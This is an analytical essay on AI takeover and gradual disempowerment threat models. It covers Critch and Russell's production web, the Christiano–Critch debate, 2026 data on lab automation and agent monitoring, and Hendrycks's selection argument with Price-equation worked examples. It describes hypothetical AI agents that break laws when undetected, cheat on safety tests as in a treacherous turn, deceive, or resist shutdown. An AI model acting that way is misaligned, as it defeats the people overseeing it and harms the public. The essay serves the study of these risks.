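Critch and Russell revised the story in 2023. The companies, which in the 2021 version were roughly trying to maximize production, now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. This makes the story easier to believe, since nobody has to give a machine a strange goal. In the revised story, life gets better in almost every country before it gets worse. Some companies keep their human workers out of idealism, and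 their competitors undercut them.

The later ending is also less certain. Humanity has to decide when and how to physically stop the web. If people do this together, they face decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. If they don't, they may end up fighting the companies, or die before they can organize a defense. Stopping the web therefore does more harm as people come to depend on it, but the reasons to stop are hardest to see when stopping would do little harm.

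### The four steps of the argument

Critch and Russell reduced the story to four steps. In the first, AI spreads while it is helping its users. This step is the least controversial, and it explains why few people object early on.

Competition pushes institutions to hand control to AI systems in two ways. They automate internally to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies, because a partner that has to wait for a meeting delays everyone. Without this preference, automated companies would remain scattered among human suppliers and customers and would not form a closed loop of trade with one another.

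People then fail to agree on when to slow down or stop, and by how much. Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. The comparison supports the claim that an industry can become hard to stop, but it tells us little about an industry that no longer serves anybody, because oil companies have employees, owners and drivers who want them to continue. For that case, Critch and Russell use an example from biology. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest other food, and end up protecting the trees because they have nothing else to eat.

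Finally, once the loop has closed, the companies need people neither as workers nor as customers, so their business gives them no reason to protect human well-being. Critch and Russell limit this claim to incentives driven by production or consumption. A company could still protect people because the law requires it, its owners insist on it, or its software is designed to do so. The last step therefore leads to disaster only if these safeguards also fail.

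### Could machines supply one another?

All of this assumes that a loop without people is possible. A hypothetical example with two industries, one making machines and the other producing energy, shows what such a loop would require.

| | Machines used | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| To make one unit of machines | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| To make one unit of energy | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The loop can sustain itself if the two industries can make more of both goods than they use up. To check this, we can write each industry's needs as a column of a matrix, with 0.3 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.3 in the bottom row. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the share of output that the industries use up when they produce in balanced proportions. It is the larger solution of λ² − 0.6λ + 0.01 = 0, about 0.58.

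Suppose the industries make 100 machines and 141 units of energy in one round of production. Making the machines uses 30 machines and 40 units of energy, and making the energy uses about 28 machines and 42 units of energy. Altogether they use about 58 machines and 82 units of energy, or about 58% of their output of each. If the companies put the surplus 42% back into production, each round could be about 70% bigger than the last.

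Now suppose the technology is worse. Making one machine takes 0.7 machines and 0.4 units of energy, and making one unit of energy takes 0.5 machines and 0.6 units of energy. The largest eigenvalue is now 1.1. Making 100 machines and 80 units of energy would use up 110 machines and 88 units of energy, so the loop runs down unless someone outside keeps supplying it.

An eigenvalue below 1 is enough only if neither industry needs labor. If the power stations need human engineers, the web depends on people who must be recruited and paid, and who could refuse to work. A real web would also include far more than two industries, and a single chemical or spare part that only people know how to make would keep it open.

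Even then, the arithmetic proves only that such a loop could run. It doesn't follow that one would form, since automated companies might go on selling to human customers for as long as those customers had money. It also doesn't follow that the loop would harm anyone, since the matrix doesn't determine whether the surplus goes into more machines or into food, houses and pensions.

### Would a loyal company join in?

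Christiano raised this question about the surplus in the comments under Critch's 2021 post. If each company's AI really did what the shareholders wanted, the company would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so for its shareholders, who need food and oxygen. If either ran short, a loyal AI would work as hard to secure it as it had to secure electricity. Christiano therefore asked why the company would ever use its resources against its own shareholders, and why a loyal chief executive, human or not, wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

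Critch answered with a story about a company's board and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the AI's understanding of what the board wants. Then the board decides the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they never agree to, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. The AI follows its instructions throughout, yet the company moves away from what anyone on the board wanted.

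Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree. He wrote that it is unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. The warning is fair, but errors compound like this only if each decision builds on the one before and nobody corrects the errors along the way.

Christiano objected that an AI that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants is a standard example of a misaligned system, the kind alignment researchers are trying to prevent. The two disagreed partly about terminology, but also about how much it costs a company to stay answerable to people.

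Christiano thought that people who spend some of their wealth on themselves lose ground only very slowly to those who reinvest everything. In his example, people on average save and invest 99% of what they have, while one person saves 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share falls by just under a third.

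Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a small advantage in speed might decide who wins. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency develops within one culture and makes that culture more productive. The other culture forms a similar group to keep up. Because the two efficient groups have the same simple aims, they cooperate better with each other than the original cultures do, and they eventually take over both.

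Christiano asked for a concrete case. He asked why American widget makers would share what they know with Chinese ones. Companies that gave away their methods would earn less and disappear. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both would benefit. But any two profit-seeking companies might do that, including ones that remain loyal to their shareholders, so such agreements give the efficient groups no special advantage.

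Christiano was right that the companies' AI in the story as written was never properly aligned, because their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that somebody trained to produce good business results. The production web therefore can't prove that perfectly loyal AI could still ruin us. Critch did establish the narrower point that alignment depends partly on what companies choose to give up for it. Even if researchers invented a reliable way to keep an AI answerable, companies could still use less of it than they would like because it slows them down. Rohin Shah concluded that the story needs both alignment and coordination to fail, and that fixing either one would make it implausible.

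Christiano's question also leaves out some people. A loyal company looks after its shareholders, but many people own no shares, and if their labor is worth nothing, they depend on taxes or generosity. Christiano noted that taxes usually move far more wealth than differences in saving do, but that only helps if governments keep collecting them for everyone's benefit.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. A few leading powers account for a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. They regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If loyal AI advisers told their leaders that everyone was about to die, there would be few enough of these powers to strike a bargain, and they could afford it. Critch replied that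 he saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until it caused an involuntary human extinction, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. Shulman still thought disaster was unlikely if the advisers were loyal, though he allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks.

Another reader objected that Critch's scenario moves too fast. The companies in it always adopt the most efficient method available, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against a change they dislike. These delays would give people more time to reach a bargain, though they wouldn't help much if nobody was trying to reach one.

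### Critch's forecast of October 2024

By 2024 Critch had become much more pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He thought there was an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any kind of thinking a person can, would be developed before the end of 2029. He attributed 35 percentage points of the risk to people losing control of one of the first AGI systems.

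The other 50 points came from what he called industrial dehumanization. In this scenario, people survive the arrival of AGI, then gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, and die from pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination. He placed 40 of the 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the following decade.

These numbers are one informed person's judgment in October 2024 and do not come from a model. They are hard to compare with Critch's 2021 figures because "at least 10%" was a lower bound for the whole century. Most of the danger he described for human industries lies after 2030, so nobody can score that part of the forecast yet.

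The mechanism had also changed. In the 2021 account, every board wished the others would stop. In 2024, Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity, an attitude he called "successionism", and to gain power as the economy automated. This answers Christiano differently, because an AI could be entirely loyal to an owner who doesn't mind if humanity ends. Critch based his view on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, many of whom had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. These remarks are troubling, but they are weak evidence of what the people who made them would do with a company. One reader pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction.

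Critch proposed protecting industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He had started a healthcare company. Another reader asked how people could defend these industries once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said that, almost by definition, humans must keep some power over machines. So the plan works only if people begin before they have lost much of their power.

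### What AI companies delegated in 2026

AI companies are a sensible place to look for the early steps of this process, because they compete fiercely and have the best tools for automating their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on how much of the company's research AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic made the estimate itself, from internal records such as Slack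 messages.

The figures on supervision are just as relevant, because Critch's board lost control by dropping its meetings. Mint reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews what the agents have already done and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, the highest-priority cases, reach a human. Staff also supervise the tasks they assign, but machines now do most of the checking, which is a move in the direction Critch described.

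OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports similar findings. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from an estimated 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for part of the rise.

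OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power. These trades were hypothetical, so the answers may be unreliable. But if they are even roughly accurate, a laboratory that refused to use agents would be at a severe disadvantage, and Critch's argument depends on that kind of competitive pressure.

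*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), by a team based at Princeton, provides evidence on the other side. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them because of poor or made-up data, and they left more than half of their budget for calling AI models unspent. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers. OpenAI's researchers also still credited people with most of the important ideas, but Infobae reported that some of the people who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had developed ideas in conversation with an AI assistant.

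The figures support one half of Critch and Russell's second step, since competing companies are quickly handing work over to machines and their staff think it is worthwhile. The figures don't cover the other half, in which automated companies come to prefer trading with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI still buy chips and electricity from companies staffed by people, and they sell to people.

### Attempts to slow down together

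The boards in Critch's reply to Christiano all wanted to slow down but never managed to agree on it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described much the same situation in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not call for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, Gold reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

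Critch's passing remark about antitrust law has also held up well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that month that any joint slowdown must not look like "collusion among the frontier labs", according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for slower progress and warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Amodei wanted AI companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, but admitted that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

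Governments were less willing. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and rejected new rules. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Neither side was ready to make the bargain that Shulman had expected of the great powers, but he was picturing leaders whose trusted AI advisers had told them that they were about to die.

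In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Some politicians wanted much stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quoted Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

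Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reported that Anthropic had imposed 14 days on itself for the time being and said it might lengthen the wait later. Amodei may have had several reasons for starting with a shorter wait, but the gap is what we would expect from Critch's argument, since a company can accept a much longer wait if its competitors have to wait too.

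Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required it, so competition still leaves companies some freedom to act alone. Amodei argued that competition can even raise standards. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Critch had allowed for this in 2021, when he wrote that not all RAAPs are bad. But a practice attracts recruits only if they can see it and care about it, and a company that waits longer than its competitors may lose more than it gains from the recruits.

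The clearest difference from Critch's production web story is that governments can still intervene without a civil war. Earlier in 2026 the United States blocked the release of powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and AFP reported that both companies complied until the government reversed the orders.

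## The argument that natural selection favors selfish AI

Critch explained why companies might hand more and more of their work to machines, but said less about what those machines would be like. Two years later, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety took up that question in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition acts on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals, and that the most successful systems will tend to spread at our expense.

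Hendrycks wanted a prediction that would hold however people end up building advanced AI. He thought we can ask which traits would help an AI design spread even if we don't know how it works. Similarly, astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity, and Darwin worked out natural selection long before biologists knew what DNA did.

### The premises and the conclusion

The argument has two premises:

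1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise use to shape AI.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. It sometimes produces altruism, but not in conditions like those of AI development.

If both are true, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks illustrated the premise about dominance with two stories. In the optimistic one, a laboratory called OpenMind finds a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. Nearly every advanced AI therefore has the character that OpenMind's trustworthy researchers chose for it.

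In the story he found more realistic, many companies adapt AI agents to their own purposes, and some give their agents looser rules than others. Competition then leads the companies to give up human oversight, much as in Critch's production web. Eventually AI systems develop the next AI systems, and the original designers' goals have little influence.

Christiano had also described a kind of selection, but it happened during training, which keeps whatever patterns of behavior score well. Hendrycks was mainly concerned with competition among systems already in use. Careful training by some developers would not end that competition, because less careful developers could still build systems that outcompeted the carefully trained ones.

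Hendrycks states the argument with varying confidence. In the paper's outline of the argument, he writes that evolutionary forces "could" make the most influential AI agents selfish. In his lecture slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he claims that advanced AIs "will be selfish". The premises support only the weaker version, since they include only the possibility that selection will dominate.

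### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks called an AI selfish if its behavior spreads its own design at others' expense, whatever the AI wants or intends. He compared this to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother then mates again sooner, so males that kill cubs leave more offspring and the behavior persists, even though lions know nothing about genes.

By this definition, an AI that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often selfish, even if it has no concept of people. So is a chatbot charming enough that users protest when the company tries to retire it. Hendrycks also counted AI that helps engineers build more capable systems that are harder to understand, and AI that helps build infrastructure so complicated that only AI can run it.

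An AI that is kind to similar AIs can still be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, which counts behavior as selfish if it helps the agent's information spread. A worker bee that stings an intruder dies, but its sacrifice is selfish in this sense because it protects relatives that carry many of the same genes.

Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. The power loom was selfish in the same sense, because it spread through the textile industry at the expense of hand weavers, but it didn't threaten human survival. The case for catastrophe depends on worse kinds of selfishness, such as deceiving people and resisting being switched off, and showing that AI will take people's jobs isn't enough to show that it will do these things.

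### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: variation (individuals differ), retention (later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). None requires genes, so they can apply to ideas or machines as well as animals.

Hendrycks's best example outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers differed in what they could do, each version kept much of the one before, and people abandoned those that worked badly. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove, but users left it anyway, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. The company now promotes Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread into a rival's product, though browsers don't have offspring. An AI design's fitness is likewise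 the rate at which people or machines copy it, imitate it or keep it in use.

Hendrycks argued that AI meets all three conditions.

**Variation.** He expected many different AI systems, because a bank and an army need different things, and because several models working together are usually more accurate than one.

**Retention.** Developers often adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. Even when they train from scratch, they reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. AI systems might also imitate one another or design their own successors.

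**Differential fitness.** People keep and copy systems that are cheap, accurate and adaptable, and drop the others.

Hendrycks argued that AI can meet the condition of retention even if it changes so fast that this year's systems have little in common with last year's. Each version only has to resemble the one immediately before it, and a large change over a year can consist of many small steps. The speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. A human generation takes decades, but he thought AI could one day go through several in minutes.

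It is hard to deny that AI meets these conditions. Hendrycks concluded that natural selection among AIs is assured and that the only remaining question is how strong it will be. But Lewontin's conditions guarantee only that some traits will spread faster than others, and those traits could be safe ones. For example, Hendrycks's own list of things that evolve includes car designs, and he noted that regulations can affect how well a design does.

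### Which traits would spread

Some of the traits that help an AI spread, above all usefulness, are good for its users. But seeming useful also helps an AI spread. The people who train an AI reward answers they believe to be true, so when they are mistaken they reward it for agreeing with them. Managers are also more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one so deeply involved in a company's daily work that removing it would be expensive. After many such decisions, the systems still running will tend to be hard to remove, even if nobody designed them that way.

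In Hendrycks's clearest example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent only "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the weaker rule can do everything the other can, and can also steal a trade secret or deceive a regulator when the reward is high and the risk is low. It may not do so often, but over time it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

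The size of its advantage depends on how well the authorities enforce the law. If they caught every offense and the fines always exceeded the profits, neither agent would gain from breaking the law, and the two would behave alike. The example therefore works best for offenses that are profitable and hard to detect.

Hendrycks cited the history of AI as evidence that competition was already eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then developed abilities that their developers had not expected. At each stage, developers accepted less control in return for better performance. This is good evidence that they will give up transparency to compete, but weaker evidence that they will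 accept deception, which few customers would knowingly pay for.

One could object that developers can choose to release unselfish systems, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. Hendrycks answered that developers are not really free to choose, because a company has to choose what keeps it competitive. He therefore saw little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here, and thought one could describe nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection.

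*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) supported this with the history of two companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and changed its structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left to found Anthropic, which at first focused on safety research but came to believe that it had to sell products too. The two cases show how competition can change what a company does even when many of its staff care about safety, but not how much choice a company still has about the character of its AI.

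### The Price equation

Hendrycks appealed to an equation by the scientist George Price to justify applying Darwin's theory outside biology. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derived, it is:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Suppose half of a population of AI agents have a constraint against breaking the law and half do not. The trait *z* is 1 for a constrained agent and 0 for an unconstrained one, so its average, *z̄*, is the share of agents with the constraint. Fitness, *w*, is the average number of copies an agent leaves in the next generation. If fitness is 1.0 for constrained agents and 1.1 for unconstrained ones, its average, *w̄*, is 1.05.

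- **Δ*z̄*** is the change in the constrained share over one generation, which is what we want to find.
- **Cov(*w*, *z*)** is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is negative if agents with the trait leave fewer copies than agents without it, and it measures the effect of selection. We calculate it by taking the average of *w* times *z*, which is 0.5, and subtracting the product of their averages, 1.05 × 0.5. The result is −0.025.
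- **E(*w*Δ*z*)** is the average difference between agents and their own copies, with more weight on agents that leave more copies. It measures the effect of transmission. If every copy is exact, it is zero.

Dividing −0.025 by 1.05 gives a change of about −0.024, so the constrained share falls from 50% to 47.6%. We can check this by counting. If there are 100 agents, the 50 constrained ones leave 50 copies and the other 50 leave 55, and 50 out of 105 is 47.6%.

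A loss of 2.4 percentage points seems small, but it adds up if the advantage lasts.

| Generations | Constrained share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 25 | 8.4% |
| 50 | 0.8% |

The figures after the first generation need an extra assumption because, as Frank explained, the Price equation in its general form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through repeated rounds of selection. The table assumes that fitness stays at 1.0 and 1.1 throughout, but the advantage might shrink, for instance if a wave of crimes by AI agents led the police to watch them more closely.

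Gardner's *Price's equation made clear* (2020) stressed that the equation is a mathematical identity. It is always true because it follows from the definitions of its terms, but it doesn't predict what will happen to any particular population. It therefore supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can act on things that aren't alive, but it gives no reason to think that selection will act against safe AI. If customers preferred law-abiding agents and copied them 10% more often, the *unconstrained* share would fall to 0.8% after 50 generations by the same arithmetic. Selection acts against safe AI only if the covariance is negative, which can only be determined from facts about markets, laws and machines.

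### What happens if developers repair their agents

So far every copy has been exact. Now suppose that in each generation, developers find a fraction *r* of the new unconstrained agents and add the constraint. Those copies then differ from the agents they came from, so the transmission term is no longer zero.

If *r* is 5%, the transmission term in the first generation is 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.05, or 0.0275. This slightly outweighs the −0.025 from selection, so the constrained share rises from 50% to 50.2%. It keeps rising until the two effects cancel, when 55% of agents are constrained. If developers repair more than about 9.1% of unconstrained agents in each generation, the unconstrained ones eventually vanish.

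In general, if unconstrained agents leave (1 + *s*) times as many copies as constrained ones, their share settles at 1 − *r*(1 + *s*)/*s*, and they vanish once *r* reaches *s*/(1 + *s*). The outcome therefore depends heavily on *s*, the size of their advantage.

| Advantage of unconstrained agents | Their long-run share if *r* is 5% | Repair rate that eliminates them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 4.8% |
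| 10% | 45% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 70% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 85% | 33.3% |

*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes the same kind of balance in genetics, where selection keeps removing a harmful mutation and new mutations keep restoring it. In the simplest case, the harmful mutation's frequency settles at the mutation rate divided by the fraction by which it reduces fitness. In the AI example, obedience to the law takes the place of the harmful mutation. It reduces an agent's fitness by one-eleventh, and the equivalent of the mutation rate is 5%, so the share of agents that obey the law settles at 5% divided by one-eleventh, or 55%.

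Frank also emphasized that the balance depends on how quickly each process works. If a generation of AI lasts six months, developers have plenty of time to find and repair a tenth of the unconstrained agents. But if agents go through ten generations between inspections, an advantage of 10% per generation compounds to 159%, and developers would have to repair about 61% of the unconstrained agents at each inspection to eliminate them. The possibility that AI might one day evolve within hours or minutes therefore matters a great deal to Hendrycks's argument.

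The example also assumes that every unconstrained agent is equally easy to find, which Hendrycks doubted. Volkswagen installed software that made its engines run more cleanly during US government emissions tests than on the road. He feared that an AI might cheat on safety tests in the same way, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, partly because people with such tendencies hold back when others would catch them.

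Suppose one agent in 1,000 drops the constraint only when nobody is watching, the rest always keep it, and developers never repair the hidden agent or its copies. If these agents keep the full 10% advantage, they will outnumber the others after 73 generations. If behaving well under observation reduces their advantage to 2%, it will take almost 350 generations. Testing therefore slows their spread even when it fails to identify them, but it won't eliminate them.

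### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection can produce cooperation as well as ruthlessness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and people often help strangers at their own expense. Hendrycks reviewed the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behavior and argued that most of these mechanisms would make AIs cooperate with one another but not with humans.

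**Reciprocity.** One animal may help another because it expects help in return, or because a good reputation will bring help from others. Either way, the arrangement lasts only while the other side has something to offer. Hendrycks accepted that AIs about as capable as people might have reason to cooperate with us, but thought that much more capable AIs would gain little from it. He remarked that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens can do little for us. Hendrycks and colleagues added that involving people in decisions would only slow such AIs down.

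People could still be useful to AIs that were better at everything, since a weaker partner can free up a stronger partner's time. Reciprocity would break down if dealing with people took more effort than their help was worth. Of Hendrycks's points, this is the closest to the 2025 gradual disempowerment thesis. Kulveit and colleagues applied similar reasoning to companies and states, which might stop serving people once they no longer need human labor.

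**Kin selection.** An animal can spread its genes by helping relatives that share them. According to Hamilton's rule, as Gardner set it out, selection favors such help when *rb* − *c* is greater than zero. Here *r* is the relatedness of the two animals (not the repair rate), *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one-half, so selection favors helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

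Hendrycks stated this condition backwards, writing that kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. Taken literally, his version would make help most likely between strangers. The correct rule still supports his conclusion. If the relatedness between an AI and a person is zero, no benefit to the person can make up for any cost to the AI. Relatedness between two identical copies of an AI is one, so selection favors helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

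He also observed that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures whether the recipient of help is more likely than average to carry the trait that selection is acting on, rather than how similar the two parties are overall.

Group selection could favor altruism, because groups whose members make sacrifices for one another may defeat groups whose members don't. Hendrycks replied that a team of AIs and people would beat a team of AIs alone only if the people improved it. He added that competition between groups breeds hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious toward others, and AIs would be more likely to treat other AIs than people as members of their group.

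Gardner explained that kin selection and group selection, which Hendrycks presented as separate mechanisms, are two ways of dividing up the same covariance in the Price equation. Kin selection separates the effect of an animal's own trait on its fitness from the effect of its companions' traits, while group selection separates differences between groups from differences within them. The total is the same either way, so if selection doesn't favor AIs that make sacrifices for people, describing it in terms of groups won't change that.

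**Morality and reason.** The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people have gradually extended their moral concern from their families and tribes to all of humanity. Hendrycks thought a very intelligent AI might likewise extend its concern to humans, but he pointed out that our safety would then depend on three assumptions. Moral claims would have to be true or false in a way that reason can discover, the true ones would have to be good for humans, and AIs that knew them would have to act on them.

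There are reasons to doubt each assumption. An AI that wanted to maximize total pleasure might conclude that it should replace people with digital minds, which could enjoy more pleasure using the same space and energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill us or lie to us but take no interest in whether our lives went well. And people often know what is right without doing it. Even if each assumption independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about one in three.

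### Enfeeblement

Hendrycks also described how people could lose control to AI that does exactly as they ask, which he called enfeeblement. People who rely on helpful machines stop practicing the skills those machines replace, and so become even more reliant on them. AI may also make the world faster and more complicated, and handing more decisions to AI may be the only practical way to keep up. He compared the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which people too weak to walk live entirely in the care of robots.

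His evidence that this has already begun is slight. He wrote that many people can barely find their way around their own neighborhoods without Google Maps, and that two-thirds of respondents in a 2021 survey couldn't spell "separate". But someone who has forgotten how to spell can still tell whether a letter says what they meant. Losing the skills people need to check an AI's work or to manage without it would be much more serious, and poor spelling is little evidence of that.

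Hendrycks and colleagues expected this to happen through "a gradual slide into dependence" rather than a violent coup. They thought even if society provided for everyone who lost their job to AI, people might have little reason to learn anything and might eventually forget how civilization works. This scenario is very close to gradual disempowerment, closer than the argument about selfishness, because it doesn't require the machines to disobey or deceive anyone.

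Selection can still make enfeeblement worse. People choose products that are useful now, so the AI that spreads fastest may be the one that leaves its users most dependent in the long run. Hendrycks gave the example of AI companions such as Xiaoice, a Chinese service that acts as a digital girlfriend. Users never have to compromise with these companions, and those who depend on one for affection will be reluctant to switch it off, even if it becomes dangerous in other ways.

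Hendrycks imagined a further stage in which AIs can edit their own values. An AI that cared about beauty or friendship as well as its own spread would tend to lose to one that cared only about spreading. He called this "fitness convergence". It takes Dafoe's idea of value erosion to its limit, where competition eliminates every value except competitive success.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks didn't think any single safeguard would be enough. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that a stack can block what one slice would let through. He divided the safeguards into objectives, internal safety and institutions.

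**Objectives** are the goals that training rewards. Like Christiano, Hendrycks warned that a system can score well without doing what people want. To avoid committing an AI to one flawed goal, he suggested a "moral parliament", in which the AI simulates delegates from several moral theories and does what they agree on. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. For example, delegates who want to maximize pleasure might promise not to replace humans if Kantian delegates let them make humans as happy as possible.

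**Internal safety** is about what goes on inside the AI. One method is to add an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines each action the AI considers and blocks immoral ones, even when nobody is watching. Another is to develop tools to search an AI's workings for signs of deception.

Hendrycks doubted that honesty alone would make an AI safe, because an honest AI might still believe something false. In one survey, 94% of academics said they were in the top half of their field. They may well have been honest, but many of them must have been wrong. An AI might likewise honestly report that a dangerous plan was good for people.

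**Institutions** are needed because well-designed AIs can still produce a result that none of them was meant to produce. Hendrycks proposed an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that would restrain any AI trying to seize power, much as people band together against a would-be tyrant. The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and would be disastrous if it turned against humanity.

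He also wanted governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation. Deaths in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. But regulators had written many of the rules after crashes, and he thought AI needed rules in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that general-purpose AI might eventually need direct public control, perhaps through an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In their ideal world, developers would spend years testing each generation of AI before starting on the next.

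Hendrycks ended with three recommendations. The first was to do more research on AI safety. The second was not to give AIs rights for the next several decades, since a right not to be switched off would take away one of the main ways people can influence which AIs spread. For the same reason, he thought developers should avoid building AIs that can suffer or that deserve rights. The third was for companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive pressures".

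In the worked example, safety research would raise the repair rate, while cooperation and regulation would reduce the advantage of unconstrained agents. Developers who can repair only 5% of unconstrained agents in each generation will never eliminate them if their advantage is 10%, but will succeed if a treaty or a well-enforced law cuts that advantage to 5%.

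## Objections to the selection argument and the evidence on it

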